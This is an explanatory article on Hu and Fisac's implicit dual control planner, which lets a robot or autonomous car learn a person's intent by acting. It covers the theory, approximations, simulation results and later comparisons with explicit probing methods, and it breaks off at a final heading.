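# Haimin Hu and Jaime Fernández Fisac on active uncertainty reduction: a robot planner that learns a person's intent by acting

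## Why a robot might act in order to learn what a person intends

Active uncertainty reduction is an approach to motion planning for robots that share space with people. A robot cannot observe what the people around it intend, yet its best course often depends on their intentions. The planner therefore chooses movements that carry out the robot's task and, when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, also reveal how a person will behave. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022), presented at the Workshop on the Algorithmic Foundations of Robotics (WAFR), describes one such planner and tests it in simulated driving.

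Haimin Hu was then a doctoral student at Princeton University under Jaime Fernández Fisac. In Robohub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025), Hu said that a robot may need to find out, for example, whether a driver wants to merge, cut in behind or stay in the lane, and how the driver will react if the robot comes closer. Hu and Fisac later wrote a longer version with two engineers from the Honda Research Institute, *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023). It covers other robots as well as people and adds a safety filter that can override the planned action.

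Both papers use overtaking as an example. An autonomous car comes up behind another car whose driver may or may not make room. The autonomous car should pass if the driver will make room, but otherwise it should hang back, because trying to pass could cause a collision. Watching from a distance reveals little about which kind of driver is ahead, because both kinds behave much alike until a car moves up beside them to pass. In one of Hu and Fisac's simulated trials, a planner that learned only from what it happened to observe stayed stuck behind a driver who was willing to make room.

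An invented example shows when moving closer is worthwhile. Suppose the driver yields with probability 0.5, and staying behind carries a penalty of 10, in units of delay and discomfort chosen by the car's designer. Overtaking carries a penalty of 2 if the driver yields and 30 if not, which averages 16, so a car that must decide at once should stay behind. Suppose the car can first nudge toward the driver's lane, which adds a penalty of 1 and reveals for certain whether the driver will yield. The car then overtakes half the time, with a penalty of 2, and stays behind half the time, with a penalty of 10. The average is 6, or 7 with the nudge included, so nudging first is better than simply staying behind. If the nudge carried a penalty of 5, perhaps because the swerve was more alarming, the total would be 11 and the car should stay behind without nudging.

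Knowing the answer lowers the sum from 10 to 6, so any nudge that adds less than 4 to it is worth making. The sum includes no separate reward for information, which has value only because the car would act differently on a yes than on a no.

### Planning over positions and beliefs

To do this calculation in general, a planner needs to represent what the robot doesn't yet know. The driver's willingness to yield is a hidden state, a fact about the person that the robot cannot observe. Hidden states can be continuous, such as a degree of attentiveness, or take one of a few distinct values, which Hu and Fisac call modes, such as "prefers the left lane" or "will not yield". The robot's belief state is its current probability distribution over the hidden state.

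The robot updates its belief state by Bayes' rule after each observation, and how much it learns depends on how it moves. In the invented driver example, a nudge might not reveal the driver's intent perfectly. If willing drivers slow down after a nudge 80% of the time and unwilling ones 20% of the time, then seeing the driver slow down raises the probability of "willing" from 0.5 to 0.8. If the car hangs back instead, both kinds of driver slow down equally often, so the probability stays at 0.5 whatever the driver does.

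Hu and Fisac's planner works by model predictive control (MPC). It plans some steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again from the new situation. Ideally, each round of planning would solve a Bellman recursion, an equation that gives the lowest expected cost from any point onward in terms of the lowest expected cost one step later:

Vₖ(x, b) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + E[ Vₖ₊₁(x′, b′) ] }

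Here x is the physical state (the positions and speeds of both cars), b is the belief state, u is the robot's action and ℓ is the cost of the current step. E is the average over the possible hidden states (weighted by b), the person's possible reactions and random disturbances such as wind. The calculation starts at the last step, where V is a final cost that the designer sets, and works backward. The robot's actions must also keep the cars out of a set of forbidden states, such as collisions.

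The next belief state, b′, appears inside the average and depends on the robot's action, so the recursion includes both the immediate cost of a nudge and the benefit of the better decisions it allows later. In the overtaking calculation, the cost to go is 10 while the belief is 0.5. It falls to 2 once the car is certain the driver will yield and stays at 10 once it is certain the driver won't, and the average of those two is the earlier 6. An exact solution would therefore probe a driver exactly as far as probing lowers the expected cost of the whole drive. Machine learning researchers arrived at the same kind of problem by a different route, and call such problems partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs).

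Nobody can compute the exact solution except in very small problems, because the minimum and the average are nested. To rate one action, the planner must average over every reaction to it, and for each reaction it must already have found the best next action, which requires another average, and so on to the end of the horizon. With five actions and five reactions per step, ten steps give about 95 trillion sequences. Real cars also steer and brake on a continuous scale, and a belief state is a whole distribution. Dividing the distributions into a grid makes the calculation finite, but Hu and Fisac note that the work then grows exponentially. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, listed much the same obstacles half a century earlier, along with the practical problem that no machine could store the right action for every possible state of information.

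### From Feldbaum to the dual control effect

Control engineers faced this problem long before autonomous cars. Feldbaum introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960), where an action both pursues the task and affects how much the controller will learn. He described it in *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) as a mixture of "trial actions of a cognitive nature" and directive actions that bring the machine to the required state.

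In the 1970s Edison Tse and Yaakov Bar-Shalom distinguished controllers that probe from controllers that only adapt. Tse called the first kind of learning deliberate and the second accidental. Learning is accidental when a controller uses each measurement as it arrives but takes no account of the measurements to come. To probe, a controller has to include future measurements in the calculation of its present action. Tse also noted that too much probing raises the expected cost, even though it promotes learning. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, called the probing kind of controller actively adaptive and the other kind passively adaptive. Active adaptation requires a problem in which the control has a dual effect, meaning that it affects both the state and the uncertainty about the state.

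In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) simulated a controller that had two moves to hold a quantity near zero, without knowing how strongly or in which direction its input moved that quantity. A controller that treated its best estimate of the strength, zero, as the truth applied no input on the first move, learned nothing, and incurred an average penalty of 24.10. A dual controller applied a sizeable input, partly to learn its effect, and reduced the penalty to 18.70. The best first move that Bar-Shalom and Tse could find by search gave 17.60. In the six other cases they tried, caution mattered more than probing, and a cautious controller that ignored future learning did slightly better than the dual one. Their dual controller was an approximation, and planning for future learning does not guarantee better results when the predictions of that learning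 are rough.

Hu and Fisac put the property into a formal definition. A control input has the dual control effect if it can change, with nonzero probability, either of two things:

- for a continuous hidden state, at least one central moment of order two or higher. The central moment of order r is the average of the r-th power of the deviation from the mean, so order two is the variance;
- for a categorical hidden state (a mode), the entropy, which is −Σ p ln p over the possible values. Entropy is zero under certainty, and for two values it peaks at ln 2, or 0.693, when they are equally likely.

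The first clause goes back to Feldbaum and to Bar-Shalom and Tse. Hu and colleagues credit the second to a 1984 work by Hijab. Moments start at order two because the first central moment is always zero, and shifting only the mean does not change how uncertain the robot is.

The dual effect is a fairly weak property. The definition requires only that an action change the controller's uncertainty, so an action that makes a driver harder to read also has a dual effect. Nor does a dual effect mean that the best controller will deliberately probe. Bar-Shalom and Tse's 1974 paper contains a theorem that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the best controller can treat its estimate as the truth if and only if the control has no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in one half of the proof and built a counterexample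 in which the controller's actions affect its uncertainty but the best policy is still to treat the estimate as the truth.

### Explicit and implicit dual control

Because the exact recursion cannot be solved in practice, dual controllers use one of two kinds of approximation. Explicit dual control, which is easier to set up, adds a probing term to a simpler planning problem, typically a bonus for information. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, noted that many approximate methods add active probing to a cautious controller, for instance through an extra term in the loss function. Implicit dual control approximates the Bellman recursion itself, so information has value only through the decisions it improves. Arcari, Hewing and Zeilinger (2019), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, developed an implicit method for general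 systems with unknown parameters, and Hu and Fisac built on a follow-up to it.

The best-known explicit planner for cars came from Berkeley. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had an autonomous car find out whether a human driver was attentive or distracted. At each step the car earned a reward of

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ · r_goal

where the first two terms are the entropy removed from the belief and r_goal is the ordinary driving reward, which covers such things as avoiding collisions. The resulting behavior looks quite natural. The car nudges into the driver's lane, brakes a little in front of the driver, or inches into an intersection, and an attentive driver reacts while a distracted one carries on. With simulated drivers, the probing car arrived at a more accurate belief than a passive one in every situation the team tried.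 Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment, and they claimed only that the method gives better estimates of the driver, leaving open whether it solves the full planning problem any better. Hu and Fisac class the journal version of this work, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, as explicit dual control, and their objection is to the weight: someone has to design the probing term and tune it, and the results can be inconsistent.

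The overtaking example shows why. Suppose a planner's calculation leaves out how it will use the answer, so that after a nudge it still expects a cost of 10 for staying behind. To make it probe, its designer adds a bonus of λ times the entropy removed. (This λ multiplies the information, whereas the Berkeley λ multiplies the driving reward.) A nudge that settles an even bet removes 0.693, so the planner nudges whenever 0.693λ is greater than the cost of the nudge. It accepts the nudge that costs 1 if λ is above about 1.44, and refuses the one that costs 5 if λ is below about 7.21, so any weight in between gets both cases right. But if staying behind costs 3 instead of 10, a perfectly informed car has an average cost of 2.5. The answer is then worth only 0.5, less than the cost of either nudge, yet a planner with any of those weights would still make the nudge that costs 1, because its bonus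 is unchanged.

| Cost of staying behind | Cost of the nudge | Expected total with the nudge | Better choice | λ that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 7 | nudge | above 1.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | stay behind | below 7.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | stay behind | below 1.44 |

No single λ works for both the first row and the last. The entropy removed is the same in all three rows, because entropy measures how unsure the car is, not how much the uncertainty matters. The toy planner is cruder than a real one, which replans as it goes and uses what it learns, but the weight has to serve the same purpose in both. Engineers still accept having to tune this weight. For example, *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) uses an entropy-based probing objective with a coefficient that sets its importance.

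A planner without such a term probes only if the cost calculation favors it. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) gives an example on a highway ramp. A merging car starts with no information about whether the driver on the main road is cautious or aggressive. After 0.8 seconds it speeds up, tracking its intended motion less closely, because the other driver's reaction should lower later costs by more than this deviation adds. The other driver yields, and the car's belief settles on "cautious".

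In 2022, Hu and Fisac wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first motion planning framework for human-robot interaction to reduce uncertainty actively without an explicit strategy or objective for gathering information. How far that holds depends on what counts as motion planning. Sadigh and colleagues had already mentioned, in a footnote, a proposal by Nikolaidis and co-workers to solve the full POMDP for a robot working with a person. A robot following a full solution probes the person's intent without any added reward for gathering information, but the proposal covered only discrete states and actions. Hu and colleagues repeated the claim in 2023, next to a table that lists two earlier planners as having both active uncertainty reduction and an automatic trade-off between learning and performance. According to the table, neither can handle continuous actions. The claim is therefore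 safest for robots that steer and accelerate on a continuous scale, where a planner cannot list every possible action. For those robots, Hu and Fisac approximated the planning recursion with a scenario tree, a branching set of sampled futures.

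## How the planner predicts, learns and chooses an action

Hu and Fisac named their planner ID-SMPC, for implicit dual stochastic model predictive control. Each planning cycle starts with the robot's current belief about the person's intent and a measurement of everyone's position and speed, which the planner treats as exact. The planner predicts how the person would respond to various robot actions and how each response would change the belief. It then looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost.

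### A model of the person

The predictions are built from basis policies, which are simple ways of behaving that a designer writes down or learns from data. The person's action a is a weighted mix of the actions these policies would produce:

a = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + …

The weights θ are continuous hidden states. Hu and Fisac's highway example has two basis policies, one for a focused driver and one for a distracted driver. The focused driver tries to avoid collisions and makes room when the robot merges in front, and the distracted driver does neither. A real driver can fall anywhere between them. The driver also has a mode, a preference for the left or the right lane. Each mode has its own version of each basis policy, and the robot keeps a separate estimate of the weights for each mode.

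Within a basis policy, the person is noisily rational, meaning exponentially likelier to take actions of higher value to them:

p(aᵢ) ∝ exp( Qᵢ(aᵢ) )

Here Qᵢ is the value of the action to the person, given the positions of both cars and what the robot is doing. If moving over is worth 2 units more to the driver than holding course, the driver is e², or about 7.4, times likelier to move over. (The 2022 preprint has a minus sign in the exponent, which would make the best actions the least likely. Hu and colleagues have the correct sign in the longer version.)

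The second example is a pedestrian at an intersection without traffic signals. The weights measure how cooperative the pedestrian is, where a fully cooperative one also tries to help the robot reach its goal. The four modes are different assumptions that the pedestrian might make about the robot:

- Nash: the robot will play its part in a local Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.
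- Protected: the robot will do whatever is worst for the pedestrian.
- Wishful: the robot will do whatever is best for the pedestrian.
- Oblivious: there is no robot to consider, because the pedestrian hasn't noticed it or is ignoring it.

A protected pedestrian might wait at the curb for a car that is already slowing down, while a wishful one might step out in front of it. The robot initially gives each mode a probability of 0.25.

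Mixing actions can produce an action that none of the basis policies would choose. If one policy swerves left and another swerves right, an equal mix drives straight ahead. Hu and colleagues show that their method also works with a different model, in which the weights multiply the values Qᵢ and the person acts on the combined value. The method mainly requires the person's effect on the next state to be expressible as a linear function of the weights, at least approximately.

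### Making the next state linear in the weights

The noisily rational model makes exact belief updates impractical. Even if the robot's belief about the weights starts as a Gaussian (a bell curve), it is no longer Gaussian after one observation, and there is generally no formula for it after that.

Hu and Fisac avoid this problem with the Laplace approximation, which replaces each basis policy's distribution with a Gaussian. The Gaussian is centered on the action with the highest value, which a perfectly rational person would take. Its variance is −1/Q″, where Q″ is the second derivative of the value function at that action. (With several action variables, the covariance is minus the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives.) For example, if the value of a sideways acceleration a is −2(a − 1)², the best action is 1, the second derivative is −4 and the variance is 0.25. When a driver has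 more at stake, the value function has a sharper peak, so the variance is smaller and the driver is easier to predict.

The Gaussian approximation is exact for a quadratic value function like this one, apart from the limits on what a car can do. It is less accurate when the value function has two peaks, as when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side. A Gaussian centered on one of those actions leaves out the other. A designer can represent such a choice with separate modes, as the highway example does for lane preference.

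With Gaussian actions, the next physical state takes a convenient form:

x′ = F(x, u) θ + f̄(x, u) + noise

The term f̄ covers everything that does not depend on the person, including the robot's motion. The matrix F determines how strongly the weights affect the next state. Its columns are the effects of the basis policies' rational actions on the person's motion. The noise combines outside disturbances with the person's unpredictability.

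This has the same form as a linear regression. The robot knows F and f̄, observes x′ and infers θ. Because F depends on the robot's action u, the robot can partly choose how informative its next data point will be.

Hu and Fisac use two shortcuts to simplify the math. The person's share of the noise depends on θ, the quantity the robot is trying to learn, so they calculate the noise from a single estimate of θ. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces some error. A Gaussian also assigns some probability to impossible actions, such as braking harder than any car can. The planner ignores the limits on what actions are possible when it updates beliefs, but it replaces an impossible action with the nearest possible one when it predicts motion.

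### How much an observation teaches

If the belief about the weights is Gaussian before an observation, it now stays Gaussian afterward. A lemma in the longer version gives the new covariance:

Σ′ = [ Σ⁻¹ + Fᵀ W⁻¹ F ]⁻¹

where Σ is the old covariance and W is the covariance of the noise. The inverse of a covariance measures precision, so the formula adds the precision of the new observation to the precision the robot already had. The main text of the 2022 preprint has a different formula, which adds an inverse term to the old covariance and would therefore raise the uncertainty with every observation, although the preprint's own appendix has the correct one.

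This example uses a single weight with a starting variance of 5, the value Hu and Fisac used, and an invented noise variance of 0.5. The starting precision is 1/5, or 0.2. If the robot stays behind, a focused driver has no reason to move over, so the driver's level of focus has little effect on the car's sideways motion, and F might be 0.1. The observation then adds a precision of 0.1²/0.5, or 0.02, and the variance falls only from 5 to about 4.55. If the robot pulls alongside, a focused driver would move over noticeably, and F might be 2. The observation then adds a precision of 2²/0.5, or 8, and the variance falls from 5 to about 0.12.

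The observed state x′ affects the new mean, which moves toward the weights that best explain what the driver did, but the new variance depends only on F, the noise and the old variance. For a given mode, the planner can therefore calculate in advance how much it will learn about the weights from the next observation. A driver who holds course beside the robot gives as much information as one who moves over, because F depends on what a focused driver would do.

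The robot updates the probabilities of the modes by Bayes' rule, after averaging over the weights it is still unsure of. Suppose it predicts that a driver who prefers the left lane will end up 1 meter to the left and one who prefers the right lane 1 meter to the right, both with a variance of 1. If the modes were equally likely and the car ends up half a meter to the left, the probability of "prefers the left lane" rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If a bolder approach by the robot doubled all three distances without changing the variance, the probability would rise to 0.98.

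Between observations, the planner uses a transition model to account for people changing their minds. This matters most when the robot is certain of the wrong mode, because Bayes' rule alone can't raise a mode's probability from zero. In both versions of the planner, the transition model doesn't depend on the robot's actions. A nudge can reveal that a driver is unwilling to yield, but the planner doesn't model the possibility that the nudge might annoy the driver into becoming unwilling. Hu and Fisac leave this kind of influence to future work.

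The covariance formula also explains why probing reveals less about a person who reacts little to the robot. If the basis policies give almost the same actions whether the robot is near or far, moving closer hardly changes F, so it hardly changes how much the robot learns. In Hu and Fisac's illustration of the highway example, uncertainty about the driver's weights falls less in the futures where the driver prefers the left lane, because the robot's movements affect that driver less.

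An oblivious pedestrian is the extreme case, because the robot does not appear in that pedestrian's value function. The robot's actions therefore don't affect how much it learns about the weights in that mode. It can still learn that the pedestrian is oblivious, because a pedestrian in any of the other three modes would be expected to react somehow to an approaching car.

### A tree that shifts with the plan

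ID-SMPC approximates the average inside the Bellman recursion with a scenario tree containing a small number of sampled futures. The root is the present, and every other node is a predicted moment with its own physical state and belief state. Each branch represents one combination of a mode, a set of weights and a noise value. The planner multiplies the driving cost at each node by the probability of reaching that node, then adds up the results.

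The plan has a separate action for every node except the last ones, where it ends. In the overtaking example, the plan can be to nudge now, then overtake in the branches where the driver makes room and hang back in the others. The first action must be the same for all branches because the robot doesn't yet know which one it is in.

Earlier scenario-tree planners for driving had this flexibility too, but they fixed their samples before the optimization began, so the spread of possible drivers was the same whatever the robot planned to do. In such a tree, a nudge adds a penalty without making the driver any easier to predict.

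In ID-SMPC the samples move. Before optimizing, the planner draws random numbers z from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. During the optimization it converts each one into a sample of the weights:

θ = μ + Σ^½ z

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the belief at that point in the tree. Take z = 1 and a mean of 0.5. If the robot hung back in the earlier example, leaving a variance of 4.55, the sampled weight is about 2.63. If it pulled alongside, leaving a variance of 0.12, the sampled weight is about 0.85. After an informative action the sampled drivers are more alike, and the robot can plan more precisely for them. The branch probabilities shift as well, because the planner updates the probabilities of the modes inside the tree.

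The random numbers stay fixed and the formula changes smoothly with the robot's actions, so an optimizer can calculate how a small change to the plan would alter both the motion and the learning. Hu and colleagues credit Bonzanini, Paulson and Mesbah with using this kind of tree in 2020, for a system that learned part of its own dynamics from data.

### Limiting the branches

The tree grows quickly. With two modes and two samples for each, every node has four children, so the tree has 16 branches after two steps and 4,096 after six. The tree grows faster with more people. If there are three people, each with four possible combinations of mode and sample, a node needs 64 children to cover every joint outcome, and the tree reaches 4,096 branches after two steps.

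Hu and Fisac therefore stop branching early. The first few steps are dual control steps, in which the tree branches and the planner updates its beliefs from predicted observations. In the remaining steps, which they call exploitation steps, each branch continues without splitting. The mode stays fixed, the weights take their average value and the noise is zero. Their highway illustration has two dual control steps and four exploitation steps. With four children per branching node, the planner would choose 69 robot actions for such a tree, compared with 1,365 if the tree branched at all six steps.

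During the exploitation steps, the robot can still plan a different action for each line, so it can act on what it learned earlier. But the planner does not account for anything new the robot might learn from observations in those steps. Each step in the simulations lasts 0.2 seconds, so the illustrated tree covers 1.2 seconds and includes learning from observation only in the first 0.4 seconds. This window moves forward each time the robot replans, but the planner would still treat a nudge as uninformative if its effect on the driver took a full second to appear.

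*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* uses the same two-phase tree. In the branching phase, each node has one child for each sampled joint reaction of the other drivers. *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025) also reports that trees grow rapidly with the number of agents, predicted behaviors or branching stages. Another option is to prune unlikely branches. Hu and Fisac suggest using a method from earlier work on fixed trees as a heuristic, but they knew of no principled way to prune a tree whose probabilities change with the plan.

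### Solving for the first action

The planner solves one large optimization problem, choosing all the robot's actions in the tree at once to minimize the expected driving cost. The actions must stay within the car's physical limits. The 2022 version also discourages collisions with a heavy penalty, and the longer version adds constraints that account in advance for its safety filter.

The problem is nonconvex, so it can have many local minima, which are plans that no small change would improve but that may be worse than some quite different plan. Standard solvers improve an initial guess step by step, so the guess can affect which plan they reach. Hu and Fisac first solve a simpler problem on the same tree, in which the robot does not learn from observation. They then compute how the robot's beliefs would change if it followed that plan, and give the result to the solver as its starting point.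 The guess contains no deliberate probing, but they report that the robot ends up driving very differently from one that uses only the simpler planner.

The robot takes the action at the root of the tree and discards the rest of the plan, except any parts it uses to set up the next cycle. It then measures the new state, updates its belief based on what the person did, and builds a new tree. Hu and Fisac released MATLAB code for the whole procedure.

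### What the theorem proves

Hu and Fisac prove that ID-SMPC has the dual control effect, meaning that its actions can change the robot's later uncertainty. The new covariance of the weights depends on F, which contains the robot's action, so the action can change that covariance. The action also affects the probability of the next observation under each mode, so it can change the entropy of the mode probabilities.

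The proof depends very little on how the planner chooses its actions. A planner that ignored future learning would shrink the covariance by the same amount if it made the same nudge. ID-SMPC differs because it predicts that reduction inside its tree and uses the prediction when deciding whether to nudge.

The proof relies on the person reacting to the robot. If every mode in the model were oblivious, F would not depend on the robot's action, and no action would have a dual control effect. The pedestrian example is an intermediate case because, in the first three modes, the pedestrian responds to the robot's position and to an assumed robot action, which may differ from the real one. A probe therefore works with a delay, because the robot has to move first and can learn about the response only from the pedestrian's next action.

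The theorem also does not establish whether the robot probes the right amount. Both papers describe implicit dual control as preserving the trade-off between learning and performance "in an optimal sense", which is true of the exact recursion. In the longer version, Hu and colleagues add that their planner generally does not achieve the optimal trade-off, because the belief updates are approximate, the expected cost comes from a limited number of samples, the branching stops early, and the solver often finds only a local minimum. They write that the planner balances learning and performance automatically, but that the quality of the balance is limited by the quality of the local solution.

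These approximations could make the robot probe too little or too much. If the planner stops branching early, for example, it may reject a useful nudge because the driver's response would come after the last dual control step. It may also nudge unnecessarily because it does not predict that the driver would soon reveal the same information anyway.

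## What the simulations showed about probing

The theorem does not establish whether ID-SMPC probes a useful amount, so Hu and Fisac tested the planner in simulated traffic. Two of the scenes are the earlier examples, overtaking on a highway and meeting a pedestrian at an intersection. A third adds two human-driven cars to that intersection.

### The rival planners

ID-SMPC had four rivals. All five planners had the same driving cost and the same method of inferring a person's intent from past behavior, so every one of them learned something during the drive. The rivals differed in what their plans left out:

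- The explicit dual planner (ED-SMPC) adds the information bonus from Sadigh and colleagues to the driving cost, so it needs a tuned weight to balance probing against driving.
- The non-dual planner (ND-SMPC) has a scenario tree but no belief updates from predicted observations.
- The certainty-equivalent planner (CE-MPC) treats its best current estimate of the person as the truth, and so makes no allowance for being wrong.
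- The game-based planner (ISA-iLQ) infers which equilibrium of a driving game the person seems to be playing and aligns its own strategy with it. It has no way to choose an action for what the action would reveal.

Hu and Fisac measured the closed-loop cost (the total cost of the path the robot drove) and the collision rate (the share of trials with a collision). A planner can usually lower one by letting the other rise, so they made several designs of each planner, from bold to cautious, by changing settings such as the collision penalty and the acceleration limits. They ran each design 100 times with different starting positions, hidden states and disturbances.

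### Fewer collisions and a quicker pass

ID-SMPC had the best trade-off between driving cost and collisions. The explicit planner also had a low collision rate, but its driving cost was consistently higher. Even the least cautious ID-SMPC design collided in fewer than 15% of trials.

That would still be a terrible record for a real car. The 2022 planners had no safety filter, only a heavy penalty for collisions, so the figure is mainly useful for comparing planners. It is also fairly imprecise, since 14% measured over 100 runs has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

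Two highway trials show where the advantage came from. In one, the robot started out certain that the driver preferred the left lane, but the driver preferred the right. Under ID-SMPC, the robot approached along the center of the road, which drew an informative reaction from the driver and left the robot room to escape. When the driver's preference later switched to the left lane, the robot turned sharply right and avoided a crash. The robot collided under all three non-dual planners. The explicit planner reduced its uncertainty early but gained little from the information in this case, because it then missed the more efficient route past the driver on the right.

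In the other trial, the driver was willing to make room. ID-SMPC overtook in 6 seconds, while the game-based planner was still stuck behind the driver when the simulation ended after 10 seconds. The certainty-equivalent planner produced an unsafe path.

There is less evidence for the scene with three people. Hu and Fisac show one representative trial, in which the robot got across, and compare only solving times with the rival planners. For the single pedestrian, they ran the full set of trials and also show four individual trials with different hidden states, none of which had a collision.

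### Too slow for its own time step

The abstract of the 2022 paper describes a planning problem that "can be readily solved by real-time gradient-based optimization methods". The simulations used time steps of 0.2 seconds, and these were the average solving times per step on a desktop computer:

| Planner | One person (seconds) | Three people (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ID-SMPC | 0.478 | 4.03 |
| Explicit dual | 0.481 | 4.17 |
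| Non-dual tree | 0.184 | 1.37 |
| Certainty-equivalent | 0.333 | 0.775 |
| Game-based | 1.92 | 19.3 |

ID-SMPC took more than twice the time step to plan with one person and about 20 times the time step with three. Hu and Fisac attribute the increase to the growth of the tree. A simulation can pause while the planner works, but a car moving at 10 meters per second covers 40 meters in 4.03 seconds. The abstract's phrase therefore fairly describes the type of solver, but not the speed that Hu and Fisac measured. With faster code, Hu and colleagues got each planning cycle below 0.1 seconds in model-car tests with one other vehicle, the simplest case.

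The table also shows no speed advantage for explicit dual control, although Hu and Fisac describe it as generally easier to solve.

### Simulated people who matched the model

A more serious problem with the 2022 tests is that Hu and Fisac used the same iterative linear-quadratic game solver to generate the simulated drivers' behavior and to calculate the action values in the planner's model of the driver. The robot had to learn the driver's lane preference and level of focus, but it already had a nearly correct model of how each kind of driver would react.

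Probing depends heavily on that model. If real drivers react differently from its predictions, the robot gives up some performance to nudge them and may draw the wrong conclusion from their response. The rival planners used the same inference method, so they benefited from the match too, but wrong predictions do less harm to a planner that never probes on purpose.

The longer version partly answers this objection. Hu and colleagues replaced the simulated people with ones that choose their movements by solving a separate optimization problem, whose settings the robot cannot access. They tried to produce behavior outside the planner's hypotheses but acknowledge that it may still differ from what real people do. They ran each design 50 times. Among the planners without a safety filter, ID-SMPC again had the best trade-off. On the highway, its boldest design scored about the same as the non-dual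 planners on the cost function but collided less often.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the differences in driving cost could be due to chance. Their F statistic compares the gap between two planners' average costs with the spread among runs of the same planner. With about 100 runs in total, chance alone would rarely produce a value above 4.

| ID-SMPC compared with | Highway | Pedestrian crossing |
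|---|---|---|
| Non-dual tree | F = 38.18 | F = 97.74 |
| Explicit dual | F = 75.49 | F = 74.34 |

All four results have p below 0.001, and the effects are large, with average costs roughly 1.3 to 2 standard deviations apart. The degrees of freedom for 38.18 imply 94 runs, while the other three tests used 100. The tests cover cost but not collisions, and they can rule out chance only within this simulator. No human took part in either study, although the longer version also replays recorded traffic and uses model cars.

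### Later comparisons with explicit probing

Other groups have since compared the two kinds of dual control. In *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025) tested five planners on the same ramp merge, with 600 runs each. The other driver was either cautious or aggressive.

| Planner | How it treats the other driver | Driving cost | Computing time (seconds) |
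|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | assumes the worst case | 578.8 | 0.047 |
| Non-reactive tree | several futures, no reactions | 314.8 | 0.324 |
| Reactive tree | several futures with reactions | 109.7 | 0.431 |
| Explicit dual | adds an information bonus to the reactive tree | 80.6 | 0.434 |
| Implicit dual | adds belief updates to the reactive tree | 68.9 | 1.148 |

Implicit dual control had the lowest cost, as it did in Hu and Fisac's tests, but most of the improvement came from adding the other driver's reactions to the tree. That lowered the cost by about 205, and adding implicit dual control lowered it by another 41. The implicit planner's lead over the explicit one was about half a standard deviation, smaller than in the longer version's tests. The explicit planner merged ahead of the other car slightly more often (47.3% of runs against 43.0%) but used nearly twice the control effort, which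 Qi and colleagues attribute to unnecessary probing.

Implicit planning took more than twice as long to compute, in a simulation with steps of only 0.05 seconds. Qi and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose the simplest adequate planner at each moment. It chose the implicit planner in 1.4% of steps, and the combined system had a cost of 72.3 with an average computing time of 0.313 seconds. This suggests that deliberate probing is rarely needed. But the average makes the system look a little readier for the road than it is, because the implicit planner would still take about a second in the few situations that need it. The simulated drivers also followed the same behavior model that the planners used, so the objection to the 2022 tests applies here too.

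*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, November 2026) reported a less favorable result. Wang and colleagues rebuilt ID-SMPC from Hu and Fisac's code, with a modified model of human reactions, and compared it with their own planner, which explicitly penalizes uncertainty about the driver. This penalty and an extra safety margin both shrink as the robot learns. Over 500 runs per scene, their planner succeeded in 94.6% of lane merges and 93.2% of intersection crossings, compared with 91.4% and 90.4% for ID-SMPC.

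This counts against Hu and Fisac's hypothesis that explicit probing is always less efficient, "even with fine tuning". But it isn't a clean test of the two approaches. The collision counts were almost the same, at 6 against 8 in the merges and 7 against 8 at the intersection. Wang and colleagues gave every planner noisy observations of the other car, whereas ID-SMPC assumes exact ones. Their own planner also links its safety margin to the robot's uncertainty, and removing that link in a separate set of runs reduced its success rate from 92.9% to 88.2%. ID-SMPC did better than an older explicit planner based on the work of Sadigh and colleagues, which succeeded in 86.6% of merges and 84.4% of crossings.

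### Replacing the tree and the human model

In the same comparison, ID-SMPC needed 0.82 seconds per step for merging and 2.12 seconds at the intersection, over the limit of 0.1 seconds set by the time step. Wang and colleagues' planner was faster but still over the limit, at 0.32 and 0.65 seconds. Of the five planners, only D-MPPI met the limit in either scene, taking 0.08 seconds for merging but 0.26 at the intersection. D-MPPI, a 2024 method, draws many candidate action sequences at random and weighs them by cost, instead of solving one large problem over a tree. Its success rates were slightly higher than those of ID-SMPC. Qi and colleagues class D-MPPI as implicit dual control too, so ID-SMPC's slowness may come more from the tree and its solver than from the implicit approach.

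Some researchers keep the tree and try to solve it faster. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* describes a planner that considers up to five other vehicles on a three-lane highway. A neural network predicts which maneuvers the optimizer will choose, such as changing lanes or staying behind a particular car, and fixes those predicted with high confidence. This settles 76.3% of the discrete decisions and makes solving 2.5 times faster on average, with almost no loss of quality. Most solves then take between 0.3 and 0.65 seconds, still too slow for steps of 0.2 seconds.

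The hand-written model of the person can also be replaced. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) combines random sampling of the car's actions with a generative model of traffic. For each course of action the car considers, the model produces a range of possible responses from nearby vehicles. In simulation, the planner was safer and more efficient than both planners that predict first and plan afterward and planners that account for reactions only passively. A designer no longer has to write down what a focused driver does, but the robot's probing would depend on whether the training data contain enough examples of drivers reacting to such moves.

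### How people react to probing

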